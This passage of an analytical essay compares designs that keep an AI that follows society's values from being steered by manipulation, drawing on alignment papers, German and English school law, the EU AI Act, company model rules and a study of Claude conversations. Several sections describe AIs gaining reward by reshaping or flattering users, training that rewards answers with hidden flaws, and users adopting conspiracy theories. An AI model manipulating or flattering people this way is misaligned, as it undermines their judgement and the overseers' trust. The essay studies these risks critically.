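where $Z_{\bar{a}}$ is what the delicate part of the world would have been like if the AI had taken some default action $\bar{a}$ instead. It gets credit for everything its action does except what it does by changing $Z$. In the example the default is to leave the rider alone, so the AI scores every trip as if he still wanted 60. Persuading him then only wastes trips.

An AI built this way has no incentive to lie to the rider or to teach him. That may be fine for a car, but it would be a poor design for a tutor.

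Outsiders can still change what an AI with a path-specific objective does. In another of their examples, an AI has to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns 1 point and the short path 10, but somebody is standing on the short path, next to a river. An ordinary AI pushes him in and takes the short path. An AI with a path-specific objective takes the long path, because it scores its plans as if he were still standing there. But if he falls in by accident, it takes the short path. Farquhar and colleagues consider this an advantage, since the AI responds to changes it did not set out to cause.

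The campaign's victims are like the man in the river. The AI didn't put them in that position, but it will make use of it. After either the course or the campaign, it reads the second rider's new answer and drives at 30.

Taking away the incentive also doesn't guarantee that the AI leaves people's values alone. In a simulation with ten types of user and ten types of article, people grew more interested in whatever the recommender showed them. A path-specific objective slowed this drift without making the recommendations meaningfully less accurate, but didn't stop it. Even a recommender that chose articles at random caused some drift. The method is therefore safe only if people's values are *stable*, meaning that accidental influence rarely does harm. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable because people already hear from many sides, but this is less plausible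 now that many people talk to the same few chatbots.

Designers also have to decide what is delicate, which Farquhar and colleagues call a complicated ethical decision. A navigation system should get credit for telling a rider that a bridge is closed, even though this changes what he wants to do. His view of how much risk he may impose on residents looks delicate. The belief the campaign attacked, about how many accidents happen on the road, is somewhere in between.

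### Eight answers to changing preferences

Carroll and colleagues compared eight approaches for an AI whose actions can change people's preferences. The approaches differ in whose judgment the AI tries to satisfy.

The most familiar answer is to judge each moment by what the person wants at that moment. In Bob's case, the first push towards conspiracy theories scores −100 because he doesn't want it, and every later one scores +100 because by then he does. An AI that plans three or more steps ahead therefore turns him into a conspiracy theorist. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for simple cases where a person has two possible states of mind and the change from one to the other can't be reversed. If the person would be more satisfied on average after the change than he could ever be without it, an AI that plans far enough ahead scores higher by changing him.

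Having the AI plan less far ahead does not solve the problem. An AI that looks only one step ahead would leave Bob alone, but it would offer people clickbait, because it would count the immediate click and ignore the later loss of trust.

The last column of the table shows the effect on the AI when outsiders run the course or the campaign after the AI has started. These entries are inferences from the definitions.

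| Rule | Whose verdict counts | Main weakness | Effect of outsiders' influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each moment | Rewards making people easier to please | AI follows both |
| Final reward | The person at the end | Rewards it even more | AI follows both |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | Locks in old values | AI ignores both |
| Natural shifts | The person as she would have been without the AI | The AI can't help her improve on that | AI follows both |
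| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each moment, but the AI may not alter how she develops | Often allows only inaction | AI follows both |
| Myopic reward | The person now, one step ahead | Clickbait | AI follows both |
| Privileged reward | One state of mind that designers pick as correct | Somebody has to pick it | Depends on the pick |
| Unambiguous desirability | Every state of mind the person could reach | Often allows only inaction | AI treats both alike |

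Final reward depends on whether people approve afterwards, so it gives an AI the most freedom to manipulate them. Carroll and colleagues think the usual chatbot training resembles it, because raters judge an answer after reading it. A flattering answer, or one with hidden flaws, can then score higher than a good one.

"Natural" in the fourth row means only that the AI did not cause the shift in values. An AI that follows natural shifts would therefore follow one caused by the campaigner's invented figures as well as one caused by a lecture.

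The last rule is the closest to a ban that still permits good influence. It allows a policy $\pi$ only if

$$EU_\theta(\pi) \geq EU_\theta(\pi_{\text{noop}}) \quad \text{for every reachable } \theta$$

where $EU_\theta$ is the total score that someone in state of mind $\theta$ would expect to give, and $\pi_{\text{noop}}$ is the policy of doing nothing. So every self the person might become has to be at least as happy with the AI's policy as with no AI at all. Of the policies that pass, the AI picks one that it can't improve for one possible self without making it worse for another.

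This works when a person's possible selves mostly agree, but on the country road they don't. Suppose the cars would go 40 without the AI, and the second rider might end up wanting either 60 or 30. Going faster than 40 is worse for the self who wants 30, and going slower is worse for the self who wants 60, so the AI can't change the speed at all. Carroll and colleagues say that if nothing the AI could do is unambiguously good, its designers might ask whether they should build it. If they build it anyway, somebody has to judge which influences are acceptable, and they could be wrong.

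All of this concerns one person, but Carroll and colleagues think the model would adapt easily to a group whose aggregate preferences change. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) examines how closely an AI should stick to a whole population's values when conditions change, when people influence each other through social networks, and when people differ from one another. It also criticises personalised assistants for targeting a user's current preferences without accounting for changes in the user and in society.

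### Extrapolated values

Coherent extrapolated volition looks like a better defence, but whether today's teaching washes out depends on where reflection leads.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that careful thought would bring anyone to 30 km/h, and that each round of imagined reflection closes half the remaining gap. Someone who starts at $x_0$ is then at

$$x_n = 30 + \frac{x_0 - 30}{2^n}$$

after $n$ rounds. A rider who starts at 60 reaches about 32 after four rounds, and one whom a wilder campaign has brought down to 10 reaches about 29. They began 50 km/h apart and end up 3 apart. With enough rounds the difference disappears, whether a lecturer or a liar caused it.

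Now suppose that reflection can end at either of two points. People who start above 45 end up at 60, and people who start below 45 end up at 30. A campaign that moves a rider from 50 to 40 shifts his present view by 10 but his extrapolated view by 30. Extrapolation would then magnify the campaign's influence instead of removing it, and it would do the same for the influence of a course.

The order of the arguments could have a similar effect, as with the twins who started with different philosophers, and somebody has to choose that order. An AI could try many orders and act only on the conclusions that come out of all of them, but it would have no guidance on questions where the order changes the answer. Nobody knows how often real people's moral views depend on the order in which they hear arguments, so it is hard to say how often the AI would be left without guidance.

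Carroll and colleagues class extrapolated volition as a privileged reward, meaning that the AI judges everything by it, regardless of what people currently want. They doubt anyone could find out what it is. The AI would have to correct for every bias in what people say, or put people in a position to judge without bias. One philosopher who described such an ideal judge thought the judge would have to be omniscient. A realistic AI would therefore start from people's current answers and correct them imperfectly, so some of the influence on those answers would remain.

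Baum notes that extrapolated volition may face other forms of manipulation. Hackers could alter the program, and killing opponents would change whose values the AI extrapolates. Someone who wanted to influence such an AI would also do better to lobby the programmers who choose the order of arguments than to teach ethics to the public.

### Correcting beliefs and leaving values alone

Carroll and colleagues mention a more modest option in an appendix, in which the AI judges its actions by what people would want if their beliefs were correct, without also extrapolating their values. They suggest it as a way to stop an AI from gaining by deceiving its users, but it would also work against outsiders who deceive them.

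Here is a toy version. Suppose a rider's preferred speed is

$$v = 70 - w \times b$$

where $b$ is the number of serious accidents he believes happen on the road each year, and $w$ is how many km/h he would give up on account of each one. The second rider starts with $b = 2$, which is the true figure, and $w = 5$, so he says 60. The ethics course raises $w$ to 20 by getting him to take the residents more seriously. The campaign raises $b$ to 8 with invented figures. Both bring him to 30.

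| | $w$ | $b$ | What he says | With the true $b$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 5 | 2 | 60 | 60 |
| After the course | 20 | 2 | 30 | 30 |
| After the campaign | 5 | 8 | 30 | 60 |

An AI that substitutes the true number of accidents drives at 30 after the course and at 40, the old median, after the campaign. It treats the two cases differently without deciding what the right speed is, which is what designers hoped to achieve by judging each influence by its method. It also does not need to know what the campaigner privately believed.

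But the survey isn't enough, because an answer of 30 fits many combinations of $w$ and $b$. The AI would also have to ask people what they believe about accidents. Keswani and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about allocating kidneys. They think an AI should adapt when people's moral views change on reflection and ignore changes caused by tiredness or wandering attention, but it is hard to tell from choices alone how and why somebody changed.

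The neat division between $w$ and $b$ may not exist, either. Carroll and colleagues say that separating beliefs from the rest of a person's state of mind is very challenging. A campaigner could invent a story about a child who died on the road, and the rider might still feel strongly about accidents after learning that it was false. His $b$ would be right again, but the lie would still affect his $w$. The AI also wouldn't correct for propaganda that relied on true but unrepresentative stories, unless it had a view about how much attention each fact deserves.

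Some beliefs are hard to classify as factual or moral. Whether a pig suffers is a factual question, but people can't settle it by looking up a figure. An AI that overrode their beliefs about it would be taking sides in a moral argument.

### Not following society's values, or following them only partly

Baum also lists some options that don't involve fixing how people's values are measured. The first is to do nothing, which he described in 2024 as the current practice. The AI then follows the survey result as it stands, which is 30 after either the course or the campaign. He rejects this option as long as there is significant potential for manipulation.

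Another design gives the AI an ethics that doesn't depend on what people value. An AI that maximised happiness, for example, would choose the speed that produced the most happiness overall, say 45 km/h. The course and the campaign wouldn't change that speed by changing people's opinions, but false accident figures might change it if they got into the AI's own data.

An AI designed to block influence on its values could still be manipulated in other ways. Baum suggests that somebody could alter the capacity of sentient beings to have experiences, which would change what maximises happiness. Hackers could also tamper with the design, and people could put pressure on the designers. Baum says in an earlier paper that when designers pick the ethics, only they have standing, meaning that only their views count. A campaigner could then succeed by convincing the design team, without having to reach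 the public.

*Position* (2026) argues that this kind of independence has a political advantage. It contrasts "preference-aligned" AI, which follows people's current preferences, with "floor-aligned" AI, which doesn't take its ethics from them. Where a few people have captured a society's institutions, most people's values may help keep those institutions in place, even after the original cause is gone. Preference-aligned AI reinforces this arrangement, while floor-aligned AI tends to unsettle it. *Position* acknowledges that floor-aligned AI could still serve as a weapon and that the captors would keep other means of coercion. The argument also requires somebody to know which societies are captured.

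Finally, Baum suggests a hybrid, which he thinks might be the best of both worlds. The AI would mainly maximise total experienced welfare, and follow society's values wherever this doesn't significantly reduce it. If $W(a)$ is the welfare an action brings about and $S(a)$ is how well it fits society's values, one way to write this is

$$\text{maximise } S(a) \quad \text{subject to} \quad W(a) \geq W_{\max} - \varepsilon$$

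where $W_{\max}$ is the highest welfare available and $\varepsilon$ is the loss that designers will accept. Suppose the best speed for welfare is still 45, and $\varepsilon$ allows anything from 35 to 55. Before anyone influences the second rider, the median of 40 is within the limits and the AI drives at 40. After the course or the campaign the median is 30, so the AI stops at 35.

The hybrid limits the damage that bad influence can do, which is valuable when the influence might be extreme. If a campaign made most people want cars to go 150, the AI would go no higher than 55. But it limits good influence by the same amount. If the welfare theory had overlooked something important, such as the interests of animals, people who noticed the omission could move the AI only as far as $\varepsilon$ allowed. Raising $\varepsilon$ gives society more say but weakens the protection against bad influence.

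### What somebody still has to decide

Most of these designs give the same result for the course and the campaign. The table shows the default speed in the country road example when outsiders run one or the other. The starting speed is 40, except for the AI in the last row, which starts at 45.

| Design | After the course | After the campaign | What designers have to judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze beforehand | 40 | 40 | Which date's values deserve to last |
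| What people would value if there were no AI | 30 | 40 if the campaign was aimed only at the AI, otherwise 30 | Whether influence aimed at the AI deserves less weight |
| Path-specific objective | 30 | 30 | Which parts of people's minds are delicate |
| Full extrapolation with one resting place | No effect | No effect | What counts as better thinking |
| Correct beliefs only | 30 | 40 | Which beliefs are false, and what counts as a belief |
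| Hybrid | 35 | 35 | Which theory of welfare to use, and how much to give up for society's values |
| Happiness only | 45 | 45 | Which moral theory is right |

Two of the designs can distinguish the lecture from the campaign when outsiders are responsible. The design that imagines a world without the AI uses motive. It discounts influence only from people who were trying to influence the AI, which would include an honest lecturer with that aim. The design that corrects beliefs uses the truth of what people were led to believe, which is closer to most people's objection to the campaign.

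It also needs the least controversial judgement in the table. Designers who disagree about meat, God and speed limits could agree that nobody should invent accident figures, and they could check the figures against hospital and police records. This approach works much better against disinformation about countable things than against slogans, emotional pressure or forced assimilation, which can change people's values without giving them false beliefs.

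It would also let campaigners change the default speed without persuading any riders. By getting a wrong figure into the official records, they could change which beliefs the AI treats as false.

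## Existing rules that forbid some influence and allow the rest

Schools, regulators and AI companies already need rules to separate acceptable from unacceptable influence, even though philosophers haven't agreed on what manipulation is. Nobody wrote these rules for an AI that follows society's values. But each rule requires certain evidence to condemn an influence, and designers who borrowed a rule for such an AI would have to collect the same evidence.

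### The Beutelsbach Consensus

For a long time, many Germans suspected civics teachers of pressing their own politics on pupils. The experts on teaching the subject were also divided, as Reinhardt (2016), in *The Beutelsbach Consensus*, recalls. In 1976 a state agency for civic education brought them together in Beutelsbach, in south-west Germany. They didn't agree on what civics was for, but the conference produced three principles for the classroom:

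- Teachers may not "catch students off-guard, by whatever means" to give them desirable opinions, because this keeps them from forming an independent judgement.
- Teachers must present as controversial whatever is controversial in scholarship and politics.
- Pupils should learn to analyse a political situation and their own interests, and to look for ways of influencing politics to suit those interests.

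Hans-Georg Wehling, who took the minutes, put a question mark after "consensus" in his title because the principles were only a proposal. German civics teachers now generally accept them.

The words "by whatever means" make the first principle a test of the effect on pupils rather than of the teacher's method. Even an honest film could break it by overwhelming them. An inspector would therefore have to find out whether the pupils could still think for themselves, which is hard to observe during a lesson. The second principle is easier to check because the inspector can compare the lesson with the public debate without knowing what the teacher privately believes.

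Reinhardt thinks the principles also suit other subjects that deal with controversial issues. If the imagined lecturer taught in a German school, she could assign her one-sided article about meat as long as pupils also heard the replies. If she left out the replies, by Wehling's account she would be well on her way to indoctrinating the pupils.

A teacher could even tell her pupils what she thinks, depending on the class. Reinhardt says that when pupils disagree, the teacher only has to moderate, and when they are hostile, she also has to enforce rules. When they all agree, she should introduce other views. When they are bored, she may provoke them with an opinion, even one she doesn't hold, as long as she explains the tactic later. On some philosophical accounts, arguing for a view one doesn't hold is a trick, but the teacher makes up for it by admitting it afterwards.

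The second principle helps keep a teacher from closing a debate that is under way, but it doesn't help to start one, because it takes its list of controversies from society. A British teacher who followed it in 1750 could have treated the slave trade as an ordinary business, because few politicians or scholars objected to it. By 1790 he would have had to present both sides, including the planters' side.

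The principles are not quite neutral either. In a passage reproduced by Berufsbildung NRW, a German website on vocational education, Wehling answers the charge that some educators had retreated into formal rules to avoid correcting their own content. He replies that the aim was a minimal consensus, not a maximal one. But even this minimum contained a value. The third principle was that pupils should pursue their own interests, which critics later thought encouraged selfishness. According to Reinhardt, in the newer version that has replaced it, pupils also consider the people a problem affects and their shared responsibility for society.

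### A climate film in English schools

English law has a similar pair of rules, which a court has applied to a deliberate attempt to change children's values. As they stood in 2007, sections 406 and 407 of the Education Act 1996 required schools and local authorities to forbid "the promotion of partisan political views" in teaching, and to take reasonable steps to give pupils "a balanced presentation of opposing views" when political issues came up.

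That year the government sent every state secondary school in England a copy of *An Inconvenient Truth*, former US vice-president Al Gore's film about climate change. Alan Johnson, the education secretary, said that "children are the key to changing society's long term attitude to the environment" and that they also influence their families. He was openly stating a plan to change society's aggregate values. Stuart Dimmock, a school governor with two sons at state school, asked the High Court to declare the plan unlawful.

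The judge, Burton (2007), in *Dimmock v Secretary of State for Education & Skills*, did not have to decide whether the film was political, because the government conceded that it was. It rested on scientific research, but it also urged people to support measures that would affect taxes, energy and foreign policy. He took "partisan" to mean one-sided, and he found four warning signs useful, which Dimmock's lawyer had suggested:

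- The material treats disputed premises as obvious, or misuses data.
- It keeps pupils from testing whether it is reliable.
- It glorifies one side and demonises the other.
- It assumes certain consequences and concludes that viewers must act in a certain way to do right.

The last sign would cover much moral argument. Singer's article on giving to charity, for example, moves from what a donation would achieve to what readers ought to do. But the article doesn't just assume those consequences, and the signs are only evidence of partisanship, not a definition of it.

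Dimmock's lawyer then argued that any teacher who showed a partisan film was promoting its views, whatever else the teacher said. Burton disagreed, because that would stop a history teacher from showing Nazi propaganda. He distinguished promoting a view from presenting it, and thought a teacher could present even a one-sided film if the class discussed it properly. Otherwise, he thought, education would be bland, and pupils would never meet views that they might strongly agree or disagree with.

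Balance did not require equal time either. The government's lawyer compared a teacher to a judge summing up a trial for the jury. If one side's case is weak, a fair summary will show it. Burton held that "balanced" meant "nothing more than fair and dispassionate", and that a teacher could give very little time to the theory that the moon is made of green cheese. He also accepted that a scientific hypothesis is not a political view just because some political groups doubt it.

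This works for climate science because Burton could compare the film with the latest report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews the research. Both sides accepted that report as the scientific consensus. There is no comparable report on whether it is wrong to eat meat. A teacher who gave the case for eating meat only two minutes, on the ground that it was obviously wrong, would be assuming the answer to the question the class was discussing.

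### The nine "errors"

Burton thought the film broadly accurate, but he picked out nine points where it seemed to go beyond the evidence. He put "errors" in quotation marks because he was ruling on education law, not on the science. The film suggested that seas might soon rise by up to seven metres, but the scientific consensus was that this would take millennia. Gore said that people from Pacific nations had had to evacuate to New Zealand, but there was no evidence that anyone had. He also described polar bears drowning as they swam long distances to find ice, but the only study either side could find reported four bears that drowned because of a storm.

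Most teachers couldn't have spotted these points by themselves, and the government's guidance hardly mentioned any. It also suggested that pupils discuss what pressure people could put on politicians to act on climate change, and every guest speaker it recommended came from an organisation on Gore's side. During the case the government rewrote the guidance to deal with all nine points and to tell teachers not to promote the film's political proposals or any others. Burton also insisted on a printed copy in each pack, because the government had only put the guidance on a website. He concluded that schools could lawfully show the film with the new guidance, but that the original package would have broken both sections.

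The judge reached this result by watching the film, reading the guidance and considering expert evidence. His test did not depend on whether any pupil had changed her mind. The ministers' wish to influence children counted against them, but it didn't decide the case, because good guidance could turn the film into material for discussion. The remedy was to give pupils more information without changing the film.

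The legal blog Head of Legal called the judgment "an unfortunate exercise in micromanagement" and its reasoning slack. The complaint about micromanagement has some force. Burton says he and the lawyers "strained to avoid becoming a drafting session", and the hearing took four days for a single film and its notes. A court could not review everything that affects a nation's values in this much detail.

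The sections also apply only to political matters. A teacher who persuades a class that it is wrong to lie to a friend has promoted a moral view, but not obviously a political one. Eating meat becomes a political matter when the class discusses farming law, but perhaps not before. A teacher could therefore change many of a pupil's values without the statute applying.

### The European ban on manipulative AI

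Article 5(1)(a) of the European Union's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, is much narrower. It prohibits an AI system only if all of the following are true:

- The system uses subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
- Their aim or effect is to materially distort the behaviour of a person or group.
- They do so by appreciably impairing people's ability to make an informed decision, so that people decide something they would not otherwise have decided.
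- The result causes significant harm to them or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

Suppose the AI in the second rider's car gives him made-up accident figures, and he starts driving at 30 km/h instead of 60. The technique is deceptive, his behaviour has changed, and the false figures kept him from making an informed decision. But driving more slowly doesn't significantly harm him or anyone else, so the AI has probably not broken this rule. It probably would have broken the rule if it had lied to make him drive at 120.

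The European Commission's February 2025 guidelines on the prohibitions contrast manipulation with lawful persuasion, which is transparent and leaves people able to decide for themselves. This is close to the idea that manipulation is hidden influence. But even a hidden technique is lawful under Article 5(1)(a) if it isn't likely to cause significant harm.

A slow change in moral values that leads to no harmful act therefore seems to fall outside the ban. The Hong Kong chatbot hid its aim, but it only led people to fill in a questionnaire differently. The Act's preamble mentions harm that accumulates over time, so the ban might apply if the changed values eventually led to a harmful decision. The change itself would still not count as a harm. To treat it as one, a regulator would have to say that the new values were worse than the old, and the article doesn't explain how to do that.

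The ban also covers only AI systems, so it wouldn't apply to a campaigner who put the same invented figures on a leaflet. It applies most naturally to cases such as AI that manipulates consumers through digital marketing, which Baum sets aside because they don't affect the values that AI systems follow. The EU's lawmakers were more concerned with what happens to the person being manipulated.

In *Manipulation* (2025), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein proposes a more general protection, a right not to be manipulated. He defines manipulation as trickery that does not respect the victim's capacity for reflective and deliberative choice. He would start with the clearest cases, such as companies that cost people money through terms they never knowingly accepted. The right would apply whether or not the trickster used AI. But philosophers who count pressure as manipulation would find the definition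 too narrow, and a right is of little use to someone who doesn't know he has been tricked. This is a bigger problem for values than for hidden fees, because people have no equivalent of a bank statement to show them how their values have changed.

### What AI companies tell their models

Companies that make chatbots can set rules for how the chatbots influence people. The constitution that Anthropic published in January 2026 allows Claude to change people's beliefs by sharing evidence and giving good arguments. Claude may appeal to someone's emotions or self-interest only if the appeal is accurate and relevant, and it may not exploit psychological weaknesses. If Claude would not be comfortable telling someone how it is influencing them, that is a sign that something has gone wrong.

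On contested political and moral questions such as abortion, Claude should by default offer balanced information and keep its opinion to itself, much as a doctor or a librarian might. It should not pretend that two sides are equal when the evidence is clear. This is roughly Burton's position on the climate film, and both work better for questions that evidence can settle than for abortion.

OpenAI's Model Spec forbids a model from steering users in pursuit of its own agenda. Steering includes psychological manipulation, hiding relevant facts and emphasising them selectively. A user may still ask for a persuasive political essay for a general audience, but not for one that exploits the characteristics of a particular person or group.

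The companies have much better evidence than a school inspector. They know what instructions they gave the model, they can test it on thousands of invented conversations, and they can keep records of real ones. But they also write the rules, interpret them and decide whether the model has followed them, whereas Dimmock could take his complaint to a judge who had no part in sending out the film.

### Counting distorted value judgements

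*Who's in Charge?*, by researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere, is the most direct attempt to apply a rule about values on a large scale. The study covers about 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. AI models read the conversations to protect users' privacy. A small model discarded those that were probably irrelevant, such as purely technical ones, which left 110,233. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated these according to written criteria.

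The study uses two very different criteria for values. The looser one measures "value judgment distortion potential", which means that users hand their moral judgements over to the AI. In one example from the instructions, a student wants to study art but her parents prefer engineering. The AI tells her that her parents are right because art leads to unemployment, which counts as moderate. A severe case might be a user who asks about his divorce, children, career and politics, and says he trusts the AI's judgement more than his own.

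Severe cases occurred in roughly one conversation in 2,100, according to Anthropic's summary. If a chatbot had 100 million conversations a day, the study's illustrative assumption, that would be about 48,000 severe cases daily. Users nearly always asked for the verdicts, with questions like "am I wrong?", and rarely argued with the answers.

The stricter criterion is for distortion that has actually happened. The user must have adopted a value from the AI, and must later express regret or discomfort about this and blame the AI for it. One model sentence is "You made me think X was okay, but it's not who I am". This is the criterion that excludes "genuine moral learning". The researchers found no cases in the 1.5 million conversations.

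### Why the strict count was zero

Claude may still have distorted some people's values. The researchers could see only one conversation at a time, so they would have missed anyone who had second thoughts the next day. They also point out that people may never notice the change. More fundamentally, the criterion can detect only influence that eventually fails. Like Orwell's hero, someone whom the AI has completely won over by bad means has no regrets, so the rater would mark the case "unknown" or mistake it for learning.

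The study also looked for people who had come to believe something untrue because of the AI, whether or not they regretted it. It found them in 0.048 per cent of conversations. In one group of about 50, users had adopted elaborate conspiracy theories, and most still believed them when the conversation ended. The rater could recognise these cases by comparing people's beliefs with the facts. It had no similar standard for their values, so it had to rely on their own complaints.

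The second rider's case would therefore belong under false beliefs. If an AI gave him the invented accident figures and he said they had convinced him, this would count as a distortion of reality in the study, whatever he thought of his new values. An honest course would normally fall under neither heading.

The looser criterion does not require regret, but it measures dependence rather than change. It counts a user who asks Claude for a moral verdict every few messages, even if the verdicts only repeat what he already thought. It does not count a user who changes his mind after arguing with Claude, or one whose existing values Claude merely endorses. An AI that encouraged a man's contempt for his neighbours might therefore not count, unless it added harsh judgements of its own.

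These choices reflect the researchers' view that values are something "each person must discover for themselves", and that an AI that substitutes its own judgement for the user's may disempower the user, however good its intentions. Many parents and ethics teachers would disagree, at least about children. People who think some values are better than others may also wonder why it is better to discover a bad value for oneself than to learn a good one from someone else.

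The ratings are rough. To check them, one person rated 50 conversations on seven scales, including several for things like emotional attachment. Claude gave the same rating 74 per cent of the time and was within one level 96 per cent of the time. But each scale had only four levels, from none to severe, so rating a mild case as moderate still counted as within one level. The first filter also discarded about 12 per cent of the conversations that the full criteria would have rated moderate or severe.

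The researchers hardly tested the strict criterion for values because they couldn't find a clear example. Yet in a separate analysis of over 500,000 user-rated conversations, they reported unusually low approval where value distortion had actually happened. The classifier must therefore have flagged some cases there, though they don't say how many or whether the cases were genuine.

User approval would be a poor substitute for these criteria. In the same set of rated conversations, users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to those with moderate or severe distortion *potential*. A company that let users decide which influence was acceptable would tend to encourage people to hand over their judgement.

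### Whether the rules would transfer

The table shows how each rule applies to the test pair. In each row, a teacher, chatbot or other party covered by the rule either passes on the invented figures as true or gives honest arguments.

| Rule | What somebody has to show | Invented figures | Honest course |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beutelsbach | Pupils could not judge for themselves, or the teacher hid a controversy | Forbidden | Allowed if pupils hear other views |
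| Sections 406 and 407 | The school promoted one side of a political issue, or was unfair | Forbidden if the issue is political | Allowed if fair and dispassionate |
| EU AI Act | An AI's trickery distorted a decision and made significant harm likely | Usually allowed at 30 km/h | Allowed |
| Company rules | The model deceived, exploited a weakness or pushed an agenda | Forbidden | Allowed |
| Strict criteria in *Who's in Charge?* | The user believes a falsehood, or regrets a value he got from the AI | Counted if he says he believes them | Not counted |

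The school rules mainly concern balance, the European rule concerns method and harm together, and the companies' rules concern method. Intent matters in several of them, but none forbids an influence because of intent alone. They therefore don't rule out ethics teaching merely because most teachers intend to influence their pupils.

For an AI that follows aggregate values, the school rules would transfer best where designers control what people hear, such as in the briefings for Frazier's citizens' council. The organisers could let outsiders inspect the briefings and attach a list of errors, as the government did with Gore's film. Even four days of hearings would be reasonable for material that shapes the values of a widely used AI. But the designers could not do the same for everything that a whole population reads, watches and hears in conversation.

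The European rule would work badly for an AI that follows society's values, because it depends on harm to particular people. Suppose a campaign uses false figures to lower a million people's preferred speeds by 3 km/h each. None of them suffers significant harm, and most would hardly notice. But if an AI sets the default speed to the mean of their answers, the default falls by 3 km/h for everybody. A rule for such an AI would need to cover damage to the result as well as harm to individuals.

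Baum suggests thinking about that damage by connecting the manipulation of aggregate values with algorithmic bias, which means that an algorithm's output favours some groups over others without good reason. His example is again the genocides of Indigenous peoples. Someone complaining of bias would have to show that a group's values counted for less than they should, which requires an agreed view of how much they should count. She would not have to prove that any particular person had been manipulated.

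The companies' rules would be the easiest to apply, at least to an AI that talks to the people whose values it follows. They forbid the AI to deceive people or push an agenda, so it couldn't use those methods to make its users easier to please. But they wouldn't restrict a human campaigner who influences the same users first.

They also would not let an outsider challenge the company's judgement. Dimmock was not a climate scientist, and he disputed more of the science than the court was willing to consider. He still got the government to correct its guidance within eight months of the plan's announcement, because the law let a parent bring the case and required the government to answer it.
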